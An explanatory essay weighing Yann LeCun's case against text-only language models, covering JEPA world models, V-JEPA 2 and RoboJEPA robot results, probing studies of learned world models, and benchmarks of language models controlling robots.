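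text: 20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

vision: 16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds both to 100 terabytes, which is fair for an estimate this rough. The comparison shows that the internet's text is not an unusually large amount of raw data, even though a person would need thousands of years to read it.

But the size of a recording in bytes doesn't measure how much anyone can learn from it. A camera pointed at a blank wall for 16,000 hours would also produce 115 terabytes at the same rate. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, whereas writers usually record what they think is worth telling, including the laws of physics. LeCun's defenders could reply that repetition helps a learner discover that objects persist and fall. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on what the data contain rather than on equal byte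 counts.

LeCun's own research also suggests that the amount of visual data is not the most important factor. V-JEPA 2, which he helped build at Meta, was trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. It learned to move cups and boxes with a robot arm, which is far less than a four-year-old can do. A child also acts on the world and sees what happens, but most of V-JEPA 2's video came with no record of actions that the system could use.

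LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Even if he is right, this limit applies to only one kind of data. Developers can also use gradient descent to train networks on images, video and robot movements.

### Why not predict every pixel

Suppose a ball hits a post and bounces one metre to the left half the time and one metre to the right the other half. A network trained with squared error to make a single prediction does best by predicting the midpoint. Its average loss is then 1, compared with 2 if it always predicts "left", but the ball never goes to the midpoint. When a network predicts a whole image in this way, the image is blurred.

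A language model avoids this problem by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Possible images are too numerous to list in this way. Even a small 256 × 256-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has more than 10^157,000 possible versions.

Calling pixel prediction "hopeless" is still too strong, because modern video generators sample one sharp, plausible future instead of averaging them all. The better objection is that a generator has to work out the position of every leaf on a tree even when the robot only needs to know where the cup is. *GURU* (2026) summarises LeCun's case this way, saying that pixel prediction uses the network's capacity on details irrelevant to planning.

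### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts an encoding of the scene, a list of numbers that a network computes from the image, instead of the image itself. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version that works in three stages:

1. Learn to encode scenes. The training program hides parts of each video. One network, the encoder, processes the visible parts, and another, the predictor, guesses the encodings of the hidden parts. The loss is the distance between the guessed and actual encodings, so the encoder does better if it leaves out details that nobody could predict.
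2. Learn the effects of actions. The researchers freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. From the encoding of the current frame, the arm's position and a movement, it predicts the encoding of the next frame.
3. Plan. A person supplies a picture of the goal, and the encoder encodes it. The program then looks for the movements with the lowest cost, where

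cost = distance between the predicted encoding after the movements and the encoding of the goal

The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new picture and the program plans again.

The first stage would fail if the encoder gave every video the same numbers, because the predictor would always be right and the encodings would be useless. To prevent this, the program computes the correct answers with a separate copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slowly changing average of the encoder's past weights. No gradient passes through this copy, so training can't lower the loss by making the answers easier to predict.

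To find good movements, the program tries many at random and then searches near the best ones. Suppose the gripper needs to move 10 cm to the right, and the program tries −4, 2, 5 and 9 cm. If it scores each movement by the remaining distance and its predictions are accurate, the scores are 14, 8, 5 and 1. The program keeps the best two movements, which average 7 cm, and draws its next candidates from around 7. V-JEPA 2 runs this search, a form of direct inference, for ten rounds of 800 candidates each.

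Gradient descent trains both the encoder and the predictor, so if JEPA succeeded completely, it would be another success for gradient descent. The search for movements works without gradients, but it doesn't change any weights. Like language models, both networks are transformers, and the second-stage predictor learns partly by teacher forcing. LeCun's dispute with the companies that build language models is therefore about the data, the training objective and how to combine the parts.

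### What JEPA systems have achieved

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a network trained to imitate recorded robot movements:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
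| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The system succeeded more often at placing objects than at merely grasping them. Chance could explain part of this, since each task had only 20 trials. The researchers also gave it more help with placing. They supplied two extra pictures, showing the object in the gripper and then near its destination, so a person had already divided the task into steps. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

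They made the same comparison with Cosmos, a video generator that they adapted for planning. Cosmos needed 4 minutes to choose each movement and never managed to pick up and place an object, while V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, describes this as a 15-fold speed advantage. The advantage per candidate movement was about 150-fold, because V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many. This is good evidence for LeCun's point about computation, although a robot that takes 16 seconds to plan each movement is still very slow.

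Planning further ahead is harder. Assran and colleagues report that the system's predictions become less accurate when they are fed back in to predict several steps ahead. LeCun's argument about compounding errors in language models therefore also applies to his own design, and the remedies are similar. V-JEPA 2 trains on some of its own predictions, and it takes in a new observation of the real scene after every movement.

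Scaling helps too. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion weights on data from 12 types of robot, including 6,692 hours with recorded actions. As they used more computation, prediction error fell smoothly and planning succeeded more often. Predictors with fewer than 2 billion weights often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, but larger ones kept it closed. In simulation, only the larger ones could solve object-handling tasks that required planning beyond the next obvious step. RoboJEPA also works from a single picture of the goal, without the intermediate pictures that V-JEPA 2 needed.

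LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. The company has $1.03 billion to develop world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), but has not yet shown that these models can do what language models can't. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice president of world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products. The company has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

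### Whether predicting sequences produces a world model

LeCun's conclusion would be weaker if networks that predict sequences learned world models anyway. The Sokoban network developed something like a world model when it came to predict the effects of its pushes, but it learned by playing. Researchers have also tested networks trained only on records of what others did.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move in sequences of moves from the board game Othello. They never showed it a board or the rules, yet almost all the moves it predicted were legal. Using probes, they could read from its internal activity which squares were empty and which held a black or white disc. When they changed this activity to represent a disc of the other colour, the network began predicting moves that were legal on the altered board, so it had built a model of the board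 and was using it to predict moves.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024 with taxi routes in New York. Their transformers learned from lists of turns and then gave directions in which nearly every turn was possible. On a real map, two routes that end at the same junction can continue in the same ways, but the networks often treated such routes differently. The map that the researchers reconstructed from a network's directions contained streets that do not exist. Closing 1% of the streets to force detours lowered the network's accuracy from nearly 100% to about 67%. A network that had learned from random drives instead of efficient routes handled detours much better, so the training data caused part of the problem.

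The same group studied planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit, without knowing about gravity. Newton's laws explain the orbits by a force, and they also apply to a falling apple. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned something like either account. To find out which, the researchers retrained such a network many times on small artificial datasets that fitted Newton's laws, and examined what it tended to learn. If it already represented the situation as Newton did, it should have found the force easily. Instead, the force laws it learned made little physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

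These studies show that a model with low prediction error may have learned a good world model, a patchy one or a set of shortcuts. The networks were small and were trained on only one kind of data, so we can't infer from the results how common such failures are in the language models of 2026. The same problem applies to JEPA, because its training also rewards accurate predictions on familiar kinds of data. Tech Times reports that research from LeCun's own circle in May 2026 found current JEPA models to be brittle.

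### Language models and robots

Language models with no usable grasp of the physical world should be poor at controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

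GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model could walk to a goal without disturbing the packages in the room. But across 90 episodes of loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

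Five practice runs are very few compared with the thousands of hours of robot data behind RoboJEPA. However, a simulation leaves out much of what makes real objects difficult to handle, such as worn parts and unexpected friction. A score also depends on how much the robot's own software does. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller.

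Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) ("DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics 2.5") describes a trial of the model at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot took metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed, with a success rate of 96%. A separate model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

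Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. The 96% figure also covers one repetitive job, so it is weak evidence of how the robot would handle unfamiliar situations. If 96% is the rate for each bracket and the errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of 20 without a mistake only 44% of the time. The laboratory tests were more varied, covering more than 200 tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) ("Google unveils its strongest robot model"), success at closing a toolbox rose from 0% with the previous model to 93%, but success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan was only 52%.

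Progress has been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks into an index. In November 2026, language models held the top two places in the index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* ("Upset at RoboColiseum") reports that in RoboColiseum, another simulated test, four leading language models beat specialised robot systems at following instructions and understanding space. All four did worse than the best specialised system at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When prompted to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The model's training had surely included the fact that pots have handles,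 but the model had not used it to predict what its own grip would do.

LeCun would expect that failure from a system with many facts and a weak world model. But a one-line hint fixed it, which suggests that the model had most of the knowledge it needed but failed to apply it. Feedback also makes up for some poor predictions, because a robot that sees the result of each movement can correct the next one. When the testers removed feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the success rate on one set of tasks fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58.

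The robot results count against LeCun's claim that acting in the physical world requires a new design such as JEPA, but they don't refute his claim about training on text alone, since all these systems take in camera images. A system may need to predict consequences to plan, but it could learn to do so inside an ordinary transformer, or write a program that does it, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. JEPA may still be the cheaper or more reliable way to get a robot to load a dishwasher. The published tests can't settle that, because the JEPA systems and the language models worked with different robots on different tasks.
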